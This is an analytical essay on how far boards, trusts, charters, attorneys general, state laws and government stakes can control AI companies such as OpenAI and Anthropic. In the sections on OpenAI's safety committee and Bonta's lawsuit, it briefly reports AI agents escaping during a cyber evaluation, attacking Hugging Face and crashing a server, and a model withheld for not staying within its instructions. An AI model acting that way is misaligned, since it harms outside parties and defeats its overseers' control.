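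Murati's silence is the best evidence that the outcome could have been different. Her complaints and screenshots had helped persuade the directors, and she testified in 2026 that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. But she told the staff none of this in November 2023. The Verge (2026) quotes Toner's complaint that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages while he was out of his job, and he asked her when to send the board the employees' letter. She was a respected executive, and she might have split the staff by telling them what she knew. We can't know how many would have listened, and Toner has an interest in blaming someone else.

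Better preparation would also have been risky. The directors kept their plan secret because they feared that Altman would stop them if he found out. If they had called Microsoft, sounded out senior researchers or asked Altman for his account, he would probably have learned of the plan and might have rallied his supporters before the vote. Boards that remove a powerful chief executive often have to choose between keeping the plan secret and building support for it. OpenAI's directors kept it secret, and on Saturday morning they had almost nobody to defend them.

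A more favourable reading is that the board gave up its decision in return for concessions. Altman gave up his seat and accepted an investigation, which he would have had no reason to do if the board had had no real power, and D'Angelo stayed on. But Altman was back on the board within four months, and the investigation ended with a finding that suited him. The directors who reviewed his conduct had also gained their seats through the deal that brought him back, although Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

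The settlement is therefore evidence that the board's formal power was worth something, but it was short-lived, which suggests that the power was worth little without allies. The testimony most strongly suggests that the board used its power poorly. Even a competent board, though, would have faced a staff with a financial reason to oppose it. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. We can't tell from the 745 signatures how many employees signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many for money, and how many for fear of being left behind.

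### Musk's lawsuit

Most of this testimony became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming that they had abandoned the charity he had helped to fund. He wanted up to $134 billion, the reversal of the 2025 reorganisation, and the removal of Brockman and of Altman, whom the directors had tried and failed to oust. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found after about two hours of deliberation that he had sued too late.

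Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. The verdict form shows that the jurors never reached the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal and that an antitrust claim remained open. The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether the directors, Altman or Microsoft had the better right to run OpenAI.

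The evidence is more useful than the verdict, though several witnesses had interests to protect. Sutskever still has a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Musk's lawyers said Nadella had been instrumental in restoring Altman and choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its people if necessary. Both accounts could be true, because the job offer put pressure on the board whatever Nadella intended.

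In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed a for-profit structure that could pay for much larger computers. Musk did not object, but according to Sutskever he insisted on control and most of the economic interest. The founders could not agree, and Musk left the board in early 2018. He had been one of the main funders, but OpenAI survived his exit and secured Microsoft's first investment in 2019. The staff's threat to leave in 2023 succeeded because OpenAI could not replace 745 people who knew how its models worked, whereas it had been able to find another rich backer after Musk left.

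### When owners and boards have prevailed

People with rare knowledge do not always get their way with an owner. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

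DeepMind's researchers knew far more about their work than Google's directors did, and any of them could have found another job. But Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its computers and salaries. DeepMind's leaders needed Google's agreement to change the legal structure, so Google only had to keep refusing. No rival had publicly offered to hire the whole staff, and the refusal gave most researchers little reason to quit at any particular moment. OpenAI's board, by contrast, had removed a popular leader and needed employees to come to work the next day.

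Boards have also removed leaders and made the decision last. In 1985 Apple's directors backed John Sculley, the chief executive, when he took the Macintosh division away from Steve Jobs, the company's co-founder and chairman. Jobs resigned that September and started another computer company with five Apple employees. Apple operated without him for eleven years. It already had a chief executive who wanted the decision to last, and nearly all its staff stayed.

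Workers without rare skills can revolt too. In June 2014 the board of Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas as chief executive during a long family feud. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, customers stayed away and the shelves emptied. Most of these workers had no other job waiting. At the end of August his relatives agreed to sell him their majority stake for more than $1.5 billion. The workers had sharply reduced the company's value to its owners, but Demoulas still had to buy formal control to get his job back for good.

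The closest parallel to Anthropic's arrangement is a trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate company, and supports a school for poor children. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company, but they turned down a $12.5 billion offer after employees and townspeople protested and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court. In November 2007, weeks after the chief executive announced his retirement, the same trust replaced most of Hershey's directors because it was unhappy with the company's results, and that change held.

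| Case | Use of formal power | How the staff responded | Offer of other work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Board dismissed the chief executive | 97% threatened to leave | Microsoft offered jobs to all | Reversed in five days |
| DeepMind, 2021 | Owner refused independence | No mass departure | Individual offers only | Held |
| Apple, 1985 | Board backed removal of a founder from his division | Five left with him | His new company | Held |
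| Market Basket, 2014 | Board dismissed the chief executive | Many stopped work | None for most | Reversed after two months, by a share purchase |
| Hershey, 2002 | Trust tried to sell the company | Public protests | None | Abandoned |
| Hershey, 2007 | Trust replaced most directors | Little resistance | None needed | Held |

Staff loyalty predicts the result best in these cases. Having another employer to go to seems to affect how quickly a dispute ends, since Market Basket's workers had none and had to hold out for two months. Money matters because it affects who can wait. Information had a less obvious effect. OpenAI's directors knew enough to act but had no evidence they were ready to share, so their knowledge did little to win anyone over. Six well-known cases can't prove much, especially since boards that win quietly seldom get much attention.

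### Anthropic's trust

If Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust used its power over the board against the founders' wishes, it would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's old board in some ways and a weaker one in others.

Anthropic's clearest advantage is financial. Unlike OpenAI in 2023, it has several suppliers and large reserves, so its directors could hold out against an angry investor for a long time. But Anthropic is now a listed company, so its share price would fall within minutes of any open fight, and employees who own stock would quickly see their losses.

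The main weakness in the trust's power is the co-founders' loyalty to one another. Dario Amodei is one of seven co-founders who have worked together for years and who left OpenAI to start Anthropic. If the trust's directors dismissed him, the others might leave too, and Google, Amazon and OpenAI could all offer them jobs and computing power. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023 was unusually dangerous to OpenAI's board because Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Outsiders can't tell from the redacted contracts whether Google, Amazon or OpenAI could offer a departing Anthropic team access to Claude.

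Anthropic's staff might divide more evenly over a founder's dismissal than OpenAI's did in 2023, depending on the reason. If the directors could show that the founder had hidden a dangerous test result, many employees might side with the board. A vague statement about candour would probably go as badly as it did for OpenAI's board.

The trustees could also take a gentler approach and replace one director when a term ends, as most shareholders do, without removing the chief executive. Nobody is likely to resign over a new director with a safety background. After two or three years of such changes, the board might delay a release, which needs much less cooperation from staff than a new research programme does. Hershey's trustees got much further by changing directors than by announcing a sale. But a slow change of directors cannot stop a model that the company plans to release next month.

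Past staff revolts can affect trustees who never face one, because trustees may decide not to dismiss the founders if they expect the staff to leave too. The founders may also hold back, because even a failed dismissal would harm them.

OpenAI's directors could plan Altman's dismissal in secret, but Anthropic's trustees could not easily do something similar because they must give notice of new directors. The notice makes a rushed and badly explained coup less likely. It would also give Anthropic's founders time to make their case to staff before the new director's first meeting, whereas Altman learned of his dismissal minutes before everyone else.

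## Do duties written into a company bind the people who run it?

Most of OpenAI's old directors lost their seats in November 2023, but its mission stayed the same, and the new directors owed it the same duty. Because such a duty applies to whoever is in charge, some people trust it more than any right to appoint or dismiss directors. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, took this view when she let OpenAI reorganise. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she secured commitments that would ensure the "ongoing primacy" of OpenAI's public safety mission. Anthropic makes a milder claim to investors, that its legal form is consistent with its commitment to safety.

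Sceptics reply that a duty nobody can enforce does not constrain managers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control over OpenAI's business was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". He points out that Sam Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024, and that OpenAI announced personalised adverts in January 2026.

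Weissman and Abiri criticise different things. OpenAI's mission is part of its founding documents, while its view of advertising was only a statement of intent. A duty binds managers more strongly when someone outside management can go to court over it and managers cannot rewrite it themselves.

### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware has allowed since 2013. Such a company's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company materially affects.

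Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have to seek long-term value for shareholders, and may look after other people only as a means to that end. In practice this leaves them wide discretion. Meta's board could delay a dangerous model because a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers, while Anthropic's board could delay it simply because it might hurt people, even if the company would never pay for the harm.

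The difference is larger when someone buys control of a company. Since the Revlon case in 1986, directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control have had to seek the best price reasonably available. In July 2026, a Delaware judge decided for the first time how this duty applies to a public benefit corporation (Cook, 2026, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*).

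The company, MPower, lends money to international students. In January 2025 it was about to break a promise to its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two of the lenders offered new money on terms that also let them convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares. Their combined stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. They would pay $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors paid in 2021. Holders of more than half the stock asked for a vote and did not get one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal, and some of the other shareholders sued.

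Cook held that MPower's directors had no duty to get the best price, because the statute required them to balance price against other things. He did not need to decide whether a court should still examine such a deal more closely than an everyday decision, because section 365(b) protects directors whose decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested, so he dismissed the case.

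Delaware's judges distinguish the standard of conduct, what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, the test a court applies afterwards. Directors of a public benefit corporation face a demanding standard of conduct but a very forgiving standard of review. Anthropic's directors could lawfully release a model now or keep testing it. They could not lawfully decide without informing themselves, or let a director with a personal stake in a customer's contract settle the matter. They also could not treat the public's interests as irrelevant, but a breach of that duty would be hard to prove against a board that kept good minutes. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) advises directors to record that they considered each of the three interests.

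The statute protects directors in two other ways. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei can vote on a release that would make him richer. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance interests properly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

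### Who can sue

Section 365(b) also states that directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but a member of the public cannot sue under it. Only shareholders can, and under section 367 they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. For a company listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

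Listing made Anthropic's purpose much easier for shareholders to enforce. Before, they needed 2% of its stock, worth more than $20 billion at the offering price. Now about 24,100 shares are enough at that price, which a church pension fund or a group of worried employees could hold. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders need the full 2% to enforce its balancing duty, worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation.

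Lower thresholds may not produce many suits. A shareholder who sues a company for putting profit before the public is paying lawyers to try to make it earn less. Greco and Guarnera note that the shareholders in Drakes Landing challenged only the search for a better price and did not argue that the committee had neglected students or MPower's mission. The law firm Weil describes case law on the duties of public benefit corporation directors as scarce, although nearly two dozen such Delaware corporations are listed or plan to be soon. There is no reliable count of shareholder suits over these duties, but no court appears to have ruled against a board for wrongly balancing profit against other interests.

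Shareholders and directors can also remove the purpose. Until 2020, a Delaware company needed a two-thirds vote to stop being a public benefit corporation. Now the ordinary rule for changing a charter applies, unless the charter sets a stricter one. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust's directors can each block such a change. xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has a similar law, but quietly dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC reported in August 2025.

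### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI's directors have stricter duties than Anthropic's because OpenAI began as a charity. It therefore needed Jennings and Rob Bonta, her Californian counterpart, not to object to its reorganisation, and both obtained conditions in return. Bonta's are in a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

Under the most important condition, OpenAI Group's directors must decide safety and security questions by considering only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. If a model looked dangerous and delaying it would cost $1 billion, they could not lawfully treat the loss as a reason to release it. On pricing, hiring or acquisitions, the usual balancing applies.

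The second main condition concerns the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The agreement also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

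Bonta is also entitled to at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review these plans. Jennings gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. Disputes under the California agreement go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

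These terms have gaps. An attorney general has a right to notice but no veto, so one who disliked a plan would have about three weeks to persuade the Foundation or prepare a lawsuit. The Foundation may also choose to give up the special shares that carry its power to appoint directors. A coalition that campaigned over the reorganisation noted in *Not For Private Gain's Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring (2025)* that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and safety could easily conflict. It also complained that unpublished documents define some of the committee's powers.

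### What anyone has used

Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and met no resistance, according to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026). He also said its requests for more information had delayed other models. This partly answers Weissman, since part of the non-profit has imposed its judgement on the business. But Kolter gave no dates in the testimony the review quotes, and he had chaired the committee since 2024, so the delays may have come before the agreement. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, published a week after the reorganisation, he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

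OpenAI's managers seem to have made its best-known decision not to release a model in 2026. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems and does not mention the committee. The managers may have acted partly because they expected the committee to object. If so, the committee influenced the decision without using its power, but outsiders cannot check this.

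The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test of the arrangement. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The company restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, three days after its agents crashed an internal server. It has not said publicly whether anyone told the committee. A power to halt releases would not have helped, because the agents escaped during testing. The committee's wider right to approve actions on safety might have helped, but only if its four part-time members had known what was happening. The coalition found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them.

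The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked for the government's AI testing centre, is joining its board and the committee. He will attend the company's board as an observer, not a member. OpenAI had promised that within a year a second director would serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and had still not named one in September. Christiano appears to fill that place, though the Californian agreement refers to a "current" director and he is new.

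There is no public sign that OpenAI has had to give the 21-day notice, or that either attorney general has gone to court over the mission-only rule. Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, published a letter in which a coalition asked Bonta to check whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments. Outsiders can do little more than ask him, because only he and OpenAI are parties to the agreement.

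Bonta did sue OpenAI, but on other grounds. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records that he served the company with a subpoena at the start of October. He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describe claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, and neither mentions the 2025 agreement. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from risky practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

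He probably chose these laws because they are easier to use. Enforcing the mission-only rule might require him to prove what directors were thinking when they made a decision, while for a public nuisance he can point to what the agents did. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on any of this yet.

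### State laws on AI developers

Charity law applies to OpenAI because of its history, but would not apply to Meta or xAI. Several states have passed laws that apply to any large developer, whatever its structure.

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

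New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not include that ban.

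Illinois's law adds an independent audit. California and New York mostly rely on what developers report about themselves, so they might never learn that a company had misjudged its own compliance. An outside auditor could find the failure, but someone in government would still have to act on it.

The California and New York penalties are small for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $1 million about every sixteen minutes. A public finding that a company had broken its safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine, especially if customers or insurers cared.

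These laws also largely let companies decide what to promise. Under SB 53 a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, but it writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company therefore has a reason to promise less. OpenAI's detailed safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers models that only its own staff use. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's rules. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the first, because it mostly covers models that outsiders use and omits a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities.

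### Promises a company can change alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known promise of this kind. In the 2023 version, the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks.

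The case for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. A director could honestly believe that this would be worse for humanity, so the change fits Anthropic's legal purpose, and a shareholder who sued would very likely lose. The trust did not prevent the change, though it gained the right to choose most of the board that same month. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as taking the same position, that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

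Critics have the better argument when they say that competition was the only thing likely to make the pledge hard to keep. A promise to pause that lapses when rivals are close would restrain Anthropic mainly when waiting would do it little harm. Still, withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than leaving in place one the company does not intend to honour.

But companies sometimes keep promises that no one enforces. Hegseth's ultimatum over military use of Claude came on the day the new policy took effect, and Anthropic kept its last two limits although no law required it to. Abiri gives Anthropic credit for this, but thinks decisions about AI in war should not depend on the "moral fortitude of a single CEO".

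OpenAI's record is also mixed. It paused some work on Astra as the model approached the critical level for cyber attacks, as its Preparedness Framework would suggest. OpenAI also promised in the framework to publish an update with suitable safeguards before any model reached that level, but it rated Astra critical without having done so. No regulator could fine it for missing that deadline unless the promise also appeared in its framework under SB 53.

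A company can still face legal action over a promise that was misleading when made. Bonta argues in part that OpenAI's safety assurances deceived the public. This risk gives companies a reason to describe their precautions accurately, but not to take more of them.

### Which duties are hardest to escape

The table puts first the duties that managers can do least to change or ignore.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Where it can fail |
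|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on AI developers | State attorneys general in California and New York | The legislature, or Congress by overriding the states | Fines are small, and companies write their own frameworks |
| Attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI | The attorneys general; the Californian agreement names a court | In California, only both parties together | The committee may not know of a danger, and an attorney general may choose not to act |
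| Public benefit purpose | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of stock in a listed company | The board and holders of a majority of the votes, unless the charter asks for more | Courts defer to informed directors, and the public cannot sue |
| A company's own safety policy | Nobody directly, unless it is also a framework under state law or deceives the public | The company | Managers can drop it when it becomes expensive |

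The White House accord belongs in the last row, since it has no legal force. Of these devices, OpenAI's conditions demand the most, because only they forbid directors to weigh profit against safety and give an outside committee power to stop a release. The attorneys general could insist on them because OpenAI needed their cooperation to reorganise a charity. Anthropic, Meta and xAI have never been charities, so no official has had the same chance to bargain with them.

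## Does a government need to own an AI company to control it?

Officials who have no charity to supervise can still try to become shareholders. The Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier administrations mostly bought shares during wars and financial crises, with Congress's approval. The Trump administration had announced no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX, but a senator, a chief executive and Trump suggested one during 2026.

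People who want public stakes in AI disagree about whether the profits or the votes matter more. A fund that only collected dividends would share AI's profits with the public but leave decisions with the people who make them now. An official with votes or a board seat could affect what a developer trains or sells, even if the public received no money.

### The 2026 proposals

In April, OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, the Financial Times reported in July that Sam Altman was floating the idea of each leading AI company giving 5% of its equity to such a fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put OpenAI's own donation at between 1% and 5% and reported that talks with the White House had lasted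 more than a year. The reported offer concerns money rather than votes or board seats.

Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion. If the Treasury sold a tenth of the shares each year while their price rose by 10% a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years, or roughly $400 a year for each American. Hill and Menke support the idea but think the sum is too small, and would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's to one that sells all its shares.

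Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, equal to half the stock of any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 per American.

Sanders's plan would also give a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, the power to vote the shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to the bill summary in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Before the bill's text came out, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reported that the government would also get equal representation on each company's board. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake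 in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing.

Trump has shown interest in government ownership but has been vague about it. In June he said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). When TIME later asked him about OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might". His officials disagree about where the shares should go, and their proposals are mainly about who gets the money. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wants to put the shares in savings accounts for children, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, prefers a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

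AP described Anthropic as open to ideas for sharing AI's gains, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that the company had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic listed in November, so the government could in principle buy its shares on the stock exchange without asking the company, if Congress provided the money.

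### How much control half the shares would give

Owning half of an AI developer would not necessarily give the government control of it. Suppose Sanders's bill became law and Meta paid the tax by issuing as many new one-vote shares as it already had shares of all kinds. The commission would own half of Meta but have only about 31% of the votes, while Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 61% to about 42%. If everyone voted, the commission would need about 70% of the other shareholders' votes to defeat him. If the law instead took half of every holder's shares with their votes attached, the commission would have half the votes and Zuckerberg about 30%.

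The commission would have even less power at Anthropic. If Anthropic doubled its stock by issuing Class A shares to the government, the founders' Class F share would gain votes too and keep its 50.1% of the general votes. The government would have about 32%. Even if it won all three of the seats that shareholders fill, Anthropic's trust would still choose the other four directors. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director, however many shares anyone else owns.

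This is presumably why Sanders wants board seats as well as shares. Congress would have to override the companies' charters to get those seats, which is a bigger step than taxing the companies. Even if the state appointed half the directors, the board could deadlock unless the law gave one side a deciding vote.

### What governments have obtained with their stakes

The table compares stakes that governments already hold or have held.

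| Company | State's stake | Votes | Board seats | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 9–10% in 2025 | Must follow the board's advice, with exceptions | None | None |
| MP Materials, a rare-earths producer | About 15% if fully converted | Normally none before conversion | None reported | None reported |
| US Steel | One share with no claim on profits | None on ordinary matters | One | Plant closures, moving jobs abroad and other listed decisions |
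| ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary | 1% | Too few to matter | One of three | Not public |
| Renault, 2015 | 19.7% | Double on shares held for two years, from 2016 | A minority | Could block changes that needed two thirds of votes cast |
| Airbus today | About 26% between France, Germany and Spain | Ordinary | None by right | Only over some defence assets |

The government's stake in Intel is the one Trump mentions most often as a model. In August 2025 the chipmaker agreed to issue 433.3 million shares to the Commerce Department in return for $8.9 billion, nearly all of which the previous administration had already awarded to Intel. The usual figure of 9.9% is the new shares as a percentage of those that existed before the deal. With the new shares included in the total, the stake was about 9%, and it has probably shrunk since, because Intel sold another 242 million shares in August 2026.

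The US Department of Commerce has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the department must vote for every nominee and proposal that the board recommends, and against any that the board does not recommend. It may vote freely only on a few matters, such as a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government.

This arrangement helps Intel's directors, although the company calls it passive ownership. Suppose the government holds 9% of the shares and three quarters of the other shares vote. Because the government's votes automatically go to the board's candidates, they would win with about 43% of the other votes. They would need half if the government didn't vote. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, argues that the directors gained a benefit that no other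 shareholder received, and that they could have issued non-voting stock instead.

The department also received a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its chipmaking foundry business falls below 51% before August 2030. At $95 a share, the price at which Intel sold stock in August 2026, the warrant would be worth about $18 billion to the government. Intel may still sell the foundry, but the warrant discourages it from doing so, because the sale would have to be worth more than that amount to its other shareholders.

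A government's contracts can give it more influence over a company than its shares do. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, and agreed to buy the magnets from a new factory. The company would probably respond more to the Pentagon as a guaranteed buyer than as a shareholder with few votes.

The US government gained power over US Steel without a share of its profits. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed federal approval to buy US Steel in June 2025, and in return it gave the president a golden share. The share lets him appoint one director, and the company needs his consent to close certain plants, move production abroad, change its name or cut its promised investment. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told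 the company that the administration would not allow it, and the company reversed the decision.

In China, state-linked funds have bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of several technology companies, including ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary cost about 2 million yuan, or roughly $300,000, and let the investors name one of its three directors. China's regulators can already suspend a service and demand changes to it, so they didn't need a stake to make companies comply. A likely reason for wanting the seat is that a director learns of plans before the company carries them out and can object while they are still easy to change.

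### Renault and Airbus

A state with a minority stake can change a company's large decisions. In 2014 France passed a law that doubled the votes of shares in listed companies if the owner had held them in registered form for two years. A company's shareholders could opt out with two thirds of the votes cast. Renault's board wanted to opt out, partly because the law would strengthen the French state, which owned 15%.

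In April 2015 the economy minister, Emmanuel Macron, announced that the state had bought more shares in Renault and now held 19.7%. Nissan, Renault's Japanese partner, owned 15% but could not vote, so the state had about 23% of the usable votes. At the shareholders' meeting three weeks later, about 60.5% of the votes cast supported opting out, which was not enough to pass. The additional shares, which cost up to €1.2 billion, may well have made the difference.

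The state's win alarmed Nissan, which feared that the French government would interfere in its business. In December 2015, after months of argument, the state gave up much of the voting power it had used its stake to win, in order to protect the partnership. It agreed to limit its votes on most matters to 17.9%, and Renault promised not to interfere in Nissan's management. The state sold the additional shares in 2017.

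In 2012, state shareholders helped stop a merger between Airbus, then called EADS, and the British arms maker BAE Systems. France owned about 15% of EADS, Germany had influence through the carmaker Daimler's stake, in which a state bank had an interest, and Britain held a golden share in BAE. The companies abandoned the merger in October, saying they could not reconcile the governments' interests. Press reports mostly attributed the failure to Germany's opposition.

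The next year EADS, now Airbus, changed its rules so that France, Germany and Spain could no longer appoint directors and no shareholder could hold more than 15%. The three governments together still own about a quarter of the company but do not run it. They accepted this partly because they had other ways to protect their interests, including special arrangements for defence assets.

### Getting results without shares

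Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 over a relationship that raised national security questions. He offered to come back, but the board refused. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then lobbied the directors, who voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him. Trump told CNBC that the board had decided "to do what we wanted them to do", as WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports. The government owned no stake in Nvidia and had no legal power to choose its chief executive.

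It is hard to know how much the lobbying contributed to Huang's reinstatement. Nvidia's share price had been falling, current and former staff had signed a petition supporting him, and the price rose by more than 31% on the day he returned. But Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* quotes Nvidia's statement that its board relied on "input from senior levels of the United States government" about security. Only officials could give that assurance, and the same administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China.

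Trump said the next day that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia too. Primack's *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (2026) reports that senior officials wanted people to take the remark seriously. By 1 December, however, Trump had not raised it with the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. The Treasury can also collect part of Nvidia's sales revenue without owning stock. Under a licensing rule from January 2026, Nvidia must hand over part of what it earns on some chips sold to China, an estimated 15–20% according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026).

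In the Intel deal, too, the government applied pressure before it got shares. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, and four days later they met. According to board papers that became public through Paisner's lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also heard that "rejection will have consequences". The government could apply this pressure because it controlled Intel's grants and many of the decisions that affect Intel's customers, which gave it more power than the shares later did.

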